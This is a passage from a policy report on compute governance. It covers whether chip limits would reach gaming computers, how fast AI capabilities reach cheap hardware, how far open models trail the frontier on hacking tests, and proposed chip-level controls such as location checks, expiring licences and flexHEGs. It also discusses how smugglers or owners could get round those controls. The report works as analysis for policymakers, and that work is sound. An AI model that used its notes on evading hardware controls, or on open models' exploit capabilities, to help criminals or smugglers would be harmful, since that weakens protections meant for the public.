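### Whether the limits would stay in the data centre

Supporters of restriction can also reply that they are not seeking to restrict home computers. In Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), Congressman Brian Mast says his bill "is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions". The text of the Chip Security Act published by the House Rules Committee (2025) applies only to chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so it would not cover an American who buys a computer in the United States.

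A limit on the speed of individual chips already covers some gaming hardware. American export rules rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. In October 2023 the government extended its controls to chips rated 4,800 or more. These included Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card rated about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090 of 2025, is rated about 6,700, while Nvidia's H100 data-center chip is rated about 15,800.

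Limits on a cluster's total performance are much further above the rating of a single gaming card. The table shows how long a single card would take to reach each limit if the best card's rating doubled every two years from 2025.

| Limit | Rating | RTX 5090s needed to reach it | When one gaming card would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on single chips, 2023 | 4,800 | One | Already has |
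| Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s | About 253,000 | 38 | Around 2035 |
| November 2026 rule on data centres | 12 million | About 1,800 | Around 2047 |

The dates could well be later, since the RTX 5090's rating is only about a quarter higher than that of its predecessor, which came out more than two years earlier. The data-centre rule that The Vanguard USA describes could therefore leave gamers unaffected for decades.

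A hardware limit that exempts home computers may lose much of its use once a model that can attack hospitals can run on a gaming computer. Legislators can then extend the limit to home computers, or leave it unchanged and rely on other defences.

Opponents of hardware restrictions expect governments to extend them. Doctorow compares copyright law to the nursery rhyme about the old lady who swallows a spider to catch a fly, then a bird to catch the spider. Companies encrypted films and songs, then had to hide the keys inside the player, then had to stop people who found the keys from sharing them. A 1996 treaty led to laws against finding or sharing the keys, but people kept copying films and songs.

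Legislators could guard against this by exempting consumer devices in the law itself, so that any extension would need a new vote. Sastry and colleagues already advise leaving small-scale computing out of such controls. A promise to keep the exemption is most believable from someone like Toner, who wants only a delay and expects to let the capability spread afterwards. It is less believable from people who want to deny terrorists the capability permanently, because they would have to give up either the exemption or the control.

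## How fast dangerous capabilities reach cheap hardware

How soon a dangerous model can run on a home computer depends on how much computing power a dollar buys, how much computing power a given ability requires, and how far developers can shrink a finished model.

### What drives the fall in cost

Suppose that price-performance rises by a factor *h* each year and that better algorithms divide the computation a given capability needs by *a*. After *t* years, training a model with that capability costs

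cost(*t*) = cost(0) / (*h* × *a*)^*t*

If price-performance doubles every two years, *h* is about 1.4. Some estimates are nearer 1.3.

The value of *a* is less certain. In early 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated it at about 3. That estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and Epoch expected a higher figure if it included later stages. Epoch has since estimated *a* at about 6 by comparing the overall capability of leading models with the computation used to train them.

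The title of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher figure. A commenter on it notes that training computation used to be a good measure of what a capability requires, but that reasoning models have weakened the connection. These models compute for longer before answering, which moves some of the computation from the developer's training run to the user's machine.

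The table shows how long a hundredfold fall in training cost would take at each rate, with *h* set to 1.41. Hardware's share is ln *h* / (ln *h* + ln *a*).

| Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time if chips stopped improving | Hardware's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 years | 4.2 years | 24% |
| 6 | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 16% |
| 60 | 1.0 year | 1.1 years | 8% |

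With better chips alone, the same hundredfold fall would take about 13 years. Stopping hardware progress completely would therefore delay the fall by only about a year at the lowest of these rates, and by about five months at the middle one.

This calculation treats hardware and algorithms as independent, which they probably are not. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes University of Chicago research on whether new methods help small models as much as large ones. On a model with 165 million parameters, three methods that work at any scale together cut the computation needed for a given result about 3.5-fold. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 10- to 50-fold gain, but only with a lot of computing power.

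If he is right, a small developer gains less from new algorithms than the average rate suggests. The three methods date from 2016 to 2022, so they amount to a gain of only about 1.2-fold a year. That figure is too low for all progress, since he tested only a few methods and left out better data and the later stages of training. More importantly for policy, he also concludes that researchers need large machines to find and check the most valuable methods, so restrictions on chips could slow *a* as well as *h*. He still expects smaller improvements to continue under such restrictions.

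### Making finished models smaller

Anyone who runs a downloaded model needs enough memory to hold it. Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which Epoch AI estimates takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter with overhead, so the model shrinks almost fourfold. This saving can't be repeated, because rounding much further does increasing damage to the model.

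Most of the continuing progress comes from training smaller models to do what larger ones did. Puri's leaderboard data suggested a tenfold reduction in model size in a year. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, is an extreme case in Epoch's data. In June 2024 it slightly outscored the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier on difficult science questions and in users' ratings. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many. OpenAI has not confirmed GPT-4's size, and a comparison with one very large model probably exaggerates the trend.

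Small models also perform well partly because developers train them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Training a small model on this much data costs the developer more than the cheapest way of training a model to the same performance. The small model is then cheaper to run for everyone who downloads it, including criminals, who pay nothing towards the training.

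Improvements in gaming hardware have contributed little to the progress towards running AI models at home. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory, and the RTX 5090, released in 2025, has 32, an increase of about 14% a year. Even if models of equal skill shrink only threefold a year, memory growth at this rate accounts for only about a tenth of that progress.

People who rent a model instead pay prices that reflect all these gains as well as competition between providers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year at the frontier. Dividing by 1.4 to remove the effect of better hardware leaves a yearly factor of between 3.5 and 7, which includes both better algorithms and thinner profit margins.

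### From the frontier to a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, to match the performance of the best models. It calculated that the largest model that would fit on a 32-gigabyte card has 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which leaves room for the supporting software and about 8,000 tokens of conversation. Epoch then drew one trend line through the best scores of models that fitted and another through the best scores of all models, and measured the average time between them.

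Models that run on a gaming card lagged the leading models by about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six months on an index that combines several tests, and twelve months on a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, then the leading model, had scored 75% the previous December. By July the best score was 87%.

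These figures suit short questions better than long tasks. Epoch notes that reasoning models can produce 20,000 tokens for one answer. Storing the working data for that many tokens takes about 15 gigabytes, which would cut the largest model that fits from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Epoch also collected existing scores instead of testing 4-bit versions on the cards, so the scores don't reflect any loss from compression. It warns that developers often tune small models to particular tests, which would mean the real lag is longer than estimated.

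Epoch AI lists no newer estimate for gaming cards among its work on open-weight models, but its later data allow a rough check. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale, Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 144.9 in February 2026. That falls between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3, released that April. The lag is therefore ten to twelve months, at the upper end of the 2025 range. One model is weak evidence, especially since its score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151 and Epoch tested a version that Alibaba hosts.

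### Open models of any size

An attacker who can rent several data-centre chips can use much larger open models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

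The "not clearly better" standard is rather generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. The capability gap suggests a similar lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of frontier progress.

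The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and measures the lag between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open model to do so. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and makers of open models seem to do so more than makers of closed ones. Part of the difference may also come from the testing, because testers who keep their questions private often run open models through outside companies, some of which serve the models badly.

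### Open models in cyberattacks

Hacking is the best-measured form of misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from work that a person with some technical background could do to work for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from February of that year.

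On The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from few networks, and AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable on that network. For an attacker with many targets, DeepSeek's low price could make up for some of the difference in capability.

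Other researchers find similar lags. A Lyptus Research study puts the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it appeared, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3, a later open model. The model beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. It did not refuse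 any of this work.

### When a benchmark lag misstates a misuse lag

Small differences in reliability matter more in long attacks. Over 32 steps, lowering the success rate per step from 95% to 90% cuts the chance of finishing without an error from 19% to 3%, though two models with those rates would score almost the same on a test of single steps. An open model that nearly matches last winter's leading model on short tasks may therefore need several more months before it can carry out the same attacks. This would fit AISI's finding of a longer lag on whole networks.

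Release dates can also be misleading, because Epoch's index includes only models with enough public results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones. When a company gives defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, they get more time than the measured lag implies.

A downloaded model can be more useful to a criminal than a closed model with the same score, because no company can monitor the downloaded copy. AISI also found that the open models' refusals barely hindered its testing. Testers tend to use simple tools. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, criticises both CAISI and Epoch for running coding tasks in a basic set-up instead of the more elaborate programs in which developers train their models. It is unclear whether better tools would help open or closed models more.

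The lag before dangerous capabilities reach cheap hardware hardly matters for fraud any more, because cheap models are already good enough. In biology, we can infer little from it about the risk from beginners who lack laboratory skills.

Testing a harmful task directly is more informative. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This shows that an open model can already do something a criminal would pay for, though it does not measure a lag.

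The measured lags also cover only how long open models took to match earlier leaders, and the next gap may close at a different speed. If an open model needs four to ten months to match the closed models that solved AISI's Zero Energy network in late 2026, it will appear during 2027, as Haigh expects. The capability would probably take longer to reach a gaming computer, because such an attack uses tens of millions of tokens and Epoch's lag for gaming cards was measured on much shorter tasks.

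### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

The leading AI developers have kept advancing so far, but Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink. In their model, described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026), two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps that budget and the other increases it 3.6-fold every year, while both benefit from the same chips and algorithms.

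The argument rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss (its error in predicting text) to the computation used in training. In a simplified form,

*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−0.15)

where *E* is error that no model can remove, *k* is a constant and *C* is computation, adjusted for better algorithms. The exponent here is approximately what one well-known scaling law implies. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error, so each step achieves less than the one before.

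Suppose hardware and algorithms together quadruple everyone's effective computation per dollar each year. If both developers start with 100 points of avoidable error, the gap between them grows to about 24 points after three and a half years. It then shrinks to 11 points after ten years and 4 after fifteen, even though the leader is by then spending more than 200 million times as much.

After ten years, the small developer has 12.5 points of avoidable error left and the leader has 1.8. Whether the small developer has caught up depends on whether one looks at the difference or the ratio. The difference is modest, but the small developer's error is about seven times as large. The ratio could matter more in a long attack where any mistake ends the attempt.

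Gundlach and colleagues allow for exceptions in contests between opponents, where small advantages can have large effects and a side whose computing power keeps growing may keep pulling ahead. Cyberattack is such a contest. They are also unsure whether the model holds for AI that learns from synthetic data or acquires skills that people do not have. But if they are right about ordinary tasks, controls on large amounts of computing will eventually do little to contain capabilities. In that case, they suggest, governments may have to consider regulating data, algorithms and research as well.

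The contrary view is that large spenders will keep their lead because cheaper AI makes it worthwhile to buy more. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the performance effect. Spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest data-centre companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. Josephson's finding that the biggest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale also supports this view.

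Epoch also gives a reason this may not last. American spending on computers rose to about 1% of the economy by 2000, then fell as a share even though computers kept getting cheaper. This may be because most people already had what they needed. Epoch expects AI to avoid this pattern if it can replace much of human labour.

The data since 2025 do not yet show the leaders losing their advantage. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open models were three months and about 7 points behind, a slightly smaller gap than in 2026. The lag on private benchmarks has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model, compared with 6 for models without reasoning ability. R1 matched several of the first reasoning model's scores within about four months, so the new method spread quickly even as the leaders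 kept improving.

Some results support convergence. The lag in hacking that AISI measured narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. In Epoch's 2025 data, models that fit on a gaming card were gaining 125 points a year in users' votes, compared with 80 for frontier models. But this may be because people voting on ordinary conversations can't tell very good models apart, as Gundlach and colleagues would expect.

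The open models that keep up still take a lot of computation to train, however. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about four million chip-hours, or $8 million if an hour costs $2. GPT-5, which scored slightly higher five months earlier, took about eleven times as much computation by Epoch's speculative estimate. These figures support the claim that the cost of a given capability falls steeply, but they are little help in estimating what a developer with $1,000 could train.

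Overall, the evidence favours a lag that stays between a few months and a year while the leaders keep advancing. Permanently denying access to any fixed capability is therefore unlikely to work, but rules aimed at the frontier are more promising. The lag may also depend on what the leaders share. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation, and this is harder when a company keeps its best model private.

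### Hardware in development

All these trends depend on chips improving at about the usual rate. Several new designs could change that rate, mainly by reducing the time and energy needed to move data. A GPU generating text for one user spends much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory.

A chip built for one model can avoid most of the wait for parameters to be read from memory by storing them in its own circuits. The Canadian start-up Taalas announced such a chip in February 2026, with the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 built in, and claimed it generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. A data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second could generate at most about 375 tokens a second if it read one byte per parameter for every token. Outsiders could see the Taalas chip's speed in a public online demonstration, but the company's claims of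 lower cost and power use are harder to check.

Such chips would change inference but not training. They would suit live impersonation, where the speed of a reply matters more than its quality. However, the owner cannot replace the model, although Taalas allows small adjustments to its behaviour. The manufacturer must also choose the model months before the chip goes on sale, so buyers always get an older one.

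Computing in memory goes further by doing the arithmetic inside the memory itself. Each cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance *G*. When the chip applies voltages *V* to the rows, the current in column *j* is

*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ *V*ᵢ

which is the sum of products that a neural network needs. The physics performs thousands of multiplications at once without moving the parameters. But the currents are imprecise, and converting them back into digital numbers takes energy. In 2023 IBM researchers reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt on a speech-recognition task, whereas Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 1.4 trillion per watt for 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison flatters IBM's chip, which calculates less precisely and ran a network with only about 45 million parameters. The first benefit would probably be longer battery life in phones, cameras and drones.

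Optical chips calculate by encoding numbers in the strength or phase of light beams, which combine as they pass through the chip. The multiplication takes very little energy, but the lasers and the conversion between light and electricity take a good deal. The American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its processor ran several standard networks with nearly normal accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt, which is less than the H100's rating. Light already has a clearer advantage in carrying data between chips. Faster links would help large training runs first, which favours the owners of data centres.

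Brain-inspired chips place small amounts of memory beside many simple processors, much as the brain stores and processes information in the same tissue. Some calculate only when a signal arrives, so they use little power otherwise. In 2023 IBM reported that its NorthPole chip recognised 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with similar technology. Each chip holds only 224 megabytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about sixteen of them even at 4 bits per parameter. The most likely early effect on misuse is a drone or camera that can recognise more images on the same battery.

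All the figures for these chips come from the companies that made them. Journal peer review adds some confidence, but an outside laboratory would still need to run the same large language model on the new chip and on a current GPU, and measure the cost and power consumption of each whole machine, because a fast circuit can lose much of its advantage once engineers add memory, cooling and software.

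The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, has the most ambitious target. Its £42 million Scaling Compute programme aims to cut the hardware cost of training large AI models by a factor of more than 1,000. The programme supports several approaches, but researchers have yet to demonstrate a reduction of that size.

A cut of that size would equal about twenty years of hardware progress at the usual rate. A $100 million training run would cost $100,000. If the improvement arrived evenly over ten years, *h* would rise from 1.4 to about 2, and with *a* at 3, hardware's share of the fall in cost would rise from 24% to 39%.

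Governments would probably get more warning of a new chip than of a new algorithm. A company has to design the chip, book time at a factory, and persuade programmers to support it, which usually takes years, while an algorithm can reach everyone the day somebody publishes it.

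## Whether limits can be built into chips

A new chip takes years to reach the market, so engineers have to start on any built-in safeguard long before anyone needs it. Researchers have proposed five main kinds. A chip could prove roughly where it is, stop working without a current permit, exchange data quickly only within an approved group of chips, sign records of its work, or carry a security module whose rules governments can change after the sale. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues worked out the ideas of permits and approved groups in a 2024 RAND report, and *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, made the wider case to policymakers.

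All five rely on digital signatures. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside each chip. The chip combines this key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this chip signed that message. A forger would need the private key, so even the chip's owner must not be able to read it.

Much of the technology needed to build limits into chips already exists. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. However, most chip security protects owners from outsiders, whereas the attacker trying to remove a limit may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

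### Checking where a chip is

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

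Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip can be no further away than

0.005 s × 200,000 km/s = 1,000 km

A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, because not every link is fibre. This gives a maximum distance of 1,500 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables take detours and computers need time to respond.

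A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves little, since a busy network could also have caused the delay. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a Singapore landmark over fibre, and a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is not in Beijing. Nearby countries are harder to rule out. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China.

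If several landmarks are used, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this method on a cloud GPU. The method ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world and accepted the true one. One of the 169 measuring stations that responded reported an impossibly short delay because its own registered location was wrong. The method discarded that measurement by looking for the location that fitted most of the others.

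Estimates of how soon governments could use such checks vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as high but estimates they would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that about one year is enough for export controls. The estimates may differ partly because rival governments checking a treaty would want stronger proof than an exporter checking a customer. Money is not the main obstacle, since one estimate puts the cost of several dozen landmarks at under $1 million over several years.

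Location checks could catch a kind of fraud that ordinary inspections miss. In the Super Micro case, according to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that the accused shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. A replica without the original chip's key would fail a location check because it could not sign the reply.

The method reveals little while chips are in transit or in storage, because they cannot sign replies then, and some high-security data centres keep their computers off the internet. Avellar and Grunewald would combine it with other checks, such as sending inspectors when the replies look wrong. An exporter could also ask a customer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if some people evade it, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive.

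### Permits that expire

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but it does not stop anyone from using the chip. Offline licensing could prevent that use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would work roughly as follows.

1. A regulator or manufacturer writes a digital licence that names one chip, has its own number, and allows a set amount of work. The issuer then signs it.
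2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which does not need a permanent connection to the issuer.
3. The chip checks the signature, the chip's name and the licence number. It rejects licences for other chips and licences with lower numbers than the last one it used.
4. A meter counts down the allowance as the chip works.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

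The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 90 days of continuous use is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles.

The size of the allowance affects how much computing smuggled chips can do. Suppose a smuggler delivers 33,000 chips, each with a fresh 90-day licence. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they could perform about 10²⁶ operations before the licences ran out, enough to train a very large model. With one-week licences, they could perform only about 8 × 10²⁴. But honest owners would then have to renew about thirteen times as often, and each renewal is a chance for something to go wrong.

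The effect of a built-in limit also depends on whether it slows the chip's memory as well as its arithmetic. In the version by Kulp and colleagues, a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its computing performance. At two operations per parameter for each token, the criminal gang with thirteen chips and a trillion-parameter model could still process about 26 tokens a second with 1% of the chips' arithmetic. At that rate, it would take the gang about a month to process 73 million tokens, the number used in GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest network. If the chips also cut their memory bandwidth to 1%, and generated one token at a time, the same attack would take about six years. A regulator who only wanted to prevent large training runs might overlook memory bandwidth.

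Commercial products already include simple versions of such permits. Intel On Demand, for example, makes customers buy licences to unlock some functions of a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licensing to existing AI chips by changing their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Adding it could take less than a year if the chips have certain security features, which are fairly common.

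A version that resists a determined owner would take longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design with 10,000 small off-switches spread across the chip, each of which checks for a valid licence. If each switch used 40,000 transistors, together they would take up only half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, but Ansari suspects they would need more to resist physical attacks.

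### Approved groups of chips

Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly. In a design called a fixed set, the manufacturer authorises a group of chips, or pod, to communicate at full speed and slows every connection outside the pod. One proposal would limit outside connections to 1 gigabyte per second.

Suppose several pods train copies of a model with 70 billion parameters and combine their corrections after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each pod must send about 140 gigabytes per step. This takes about 0.16 seconds at 900 gigabytes per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100's fastest links. At 1 gigabyte per second it takes 140 seconds, so a training run with a million steps would spend over four years exchanging data.

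Newer training methods weaken this limit because they exchange data much less often. According to Ansari, the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes during training. At that interval, a 140-second exchange would add about 6% to the training time. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it is unclear whether they can keep up with frontier models.

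O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on the number of chips that may connect, which a regulator can raise or lower. Each chip has a secure identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. This would suit a company whose needs change, and broken chips would be easier to replace than in a fixed set. One way to enforce the cap is to encrypt all data leaving a chip and give the keys only to approved partners. The H100 can already encrypt some of its connections, but not the fast links between chips.

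Either design could enforce Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s per uninspected cluster, but that limit would still allow the gang's thirteen chips.

### Signed records of work

A chip can also report how much computation it has done without restricting its owner. A meter counts the operations, the chip signs the total, and the owner passes the record to a regulator. If 3,000 chips share a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, each record shows only about 2 × 10²¹, so the regulator has to add the records together to learn the size of the run. Someone also has to check that no records are missing, which requires a list of all the chips and how they are connected.

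The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for reports on how a chip is used, but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because their designers meant them to help programmers find faults.

A count also does not show what the work was for. Software can help by analysing patterns in power consumption and network traffic, for example, and it has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in a dataset from a cooperative computing centre. Suppose one job in a hundred is AI training and the software misclassifies one in twenty jobs of each kind. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Such flags may be good enough for deciding where to send inspectors, but they would be a poor reason to switch off someone's chips.

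More detailed reports could show how a model was trained. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, suggested in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's parameters during training and a digital fingerprint of it. An inspector could later repeat a short stretch of the training to check that one snapshot leads to the next. The inspector would have to do this on computers that both sides trust, because the snapshots contain the company's most valuable secrets.

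With confidential computing, the inspector might not need to see those secrets. A sealed area of the chip runs a test and signs the result without revealing the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that Nvidia's version did not yet work across several GPUs, so it could not cover a large training run.

### Rules that can change after the sale

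Petrie and colleagues would combine all these functions in a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and a secure enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. The second processor can read the data and instructions going in and out, and check them against a set of rules. It can also sign statements such as "this model took less than a given amount of computation to train", and can do so without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

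If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by destroying tiny fuses. Even rare false alarms would therefore be expensive. If each device had one every hundred years on average, a cluster of 3,000 devices would have about five during a two-month training run.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass such a device without destroying the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. In the 2025 design, either the owner or several governments together could set the rules. The device might have to install an update every three months to keep working.

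If five governments share control and any three can approve an update, no single government can change the rules. But if three of them fall out with the others and stop signing updates, every device could stop working within three months. Petrie and colleagues consider including "irrevocably allowed workloads", work that no later rule could block. That would reassure owners but permanently weaken the governments' control.

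*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that, instead of enforcing rules, the device could issue a certificate that the owner is free to show to others. A company might use one to prove to a customer that it had followed a safety rule. Many governments would accept this more easily than a chip controlled by a foreign authority.

FlexHEGs could also protect a company's model from theft. The company would encrypt the parameters so that only approved devices could read them, and a thief who copied the file could not use it. The approved devices would run the model only with its safeguards switched on. Of the five mechanisms, only this one directly protects the model as well as controlling the chip.

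*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes flexHEGs as "conceptual". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

The table shows what each mechanism could enforce and how mature it was in April 2026. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires research and development" means it seems possible but has no working prototype.

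| Mechanism | What it could enforce | Maturity according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Bans on moving chips to certain countries, if combined with a licence | Near-term in software; a tamper-resistant version requires research and development |
| Licensing | Expiry of stolen or smuggled chips; conditions on use | Requires research and development, though existing security features provide a start |
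| Fixed sets | A maximum cluster size | Speculative on the chip itself; near-term using outside network equipment |
| Use reports | Duties to report large training runs | Requires research and development |
| Flexible guarantees | Any of the above, with rules that can change | Requires research and development |

Ansari based these ratings on published work, not laboratory tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Location verification is the most mature mechanism. The mechanisms that would help most with a treaty are generally the least mature, because they have to be convincing to governments that distrust each other.

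### How secure the chips need to be

Nobody has shown that any of these mechanisms can withstand a well-resourced state that possesses the chips. How much this matters depends on who owns the chips and whether inspectors can visit.

A company with a large business to protect may follow the rules because it fears getting caught. For such companies, and for governments that have signed a treaty, Ansari thinks it may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. International nuclear inspections work in a similar way. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident first and working towards chips that resist tampering without inspections.

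Traces of tampering don't help when nobody knows where the chip is. Against a smuggler or a criminal gang, the mechanism has to hold on its own or at least make the chip more expensive to use. If defeating it adds $10,000 to the cost of a $30,000 chip, computing costs the attacker a third more. If costs fall as fast as the image classifier's training cost did, that increase delays the attacker by about eleven weeks. The delay would be even shorter if someone could exploit a flaw through software alone, because a single program might unlock every chip of the same type.

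### Chips already sold

Every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without these mechanisms. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity grows *g*-fold each year and every chip made after some date has the mechanism. After *t* years, the older chips provide

1 / *g*^*t*

of the total. If capacity triples each year, their share falls to a third after one year, 11% after two and about 1% after four.

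The total computing power of unprotected chips falls only when chips break or owners throw them away. A million such chips would be enough for more than 300 clusters of 3,000 chips, or almost 77,000 clusters of thirteen. At the frontier, the unprotected chips' share of all computing power matters more, but for a fixed capability the total amount matters more, and existing chips become more useful each year.

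If capacity keeps tripling every year, starting two years later leaves nine times as much computing power outside the scheme. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the mechanisms secure enough. At that rate, the computing power outside the scheme would grow about fivefold in 18 months and 81-fold in four years. According to Ansari, spreading the new chips widely enough would then take about four more years.

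The formula also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If a tenth of new capacity comes from manufacturers that don't, the unprotected share after two years is 20% instead of 11%, and unprotected computing power has grown by 80%. CNAS thinks a few allied countries could still cover nearly all cutting-edge AI chips, because they control the supply chain. That will change if China succeeds in making advanced chips.

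Updating the firmware of existing chips would reduce the gap. O'Gara and colleagues consider this especially valuable because hardware changes can take several years. Updates work best with owners who need the manufacturer's support, while a smuggler has a strong reason to refuse one that adds a licence. Governments could also phase in the requirements, as *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends, starting with location checks and adding others as engineers make them secure.

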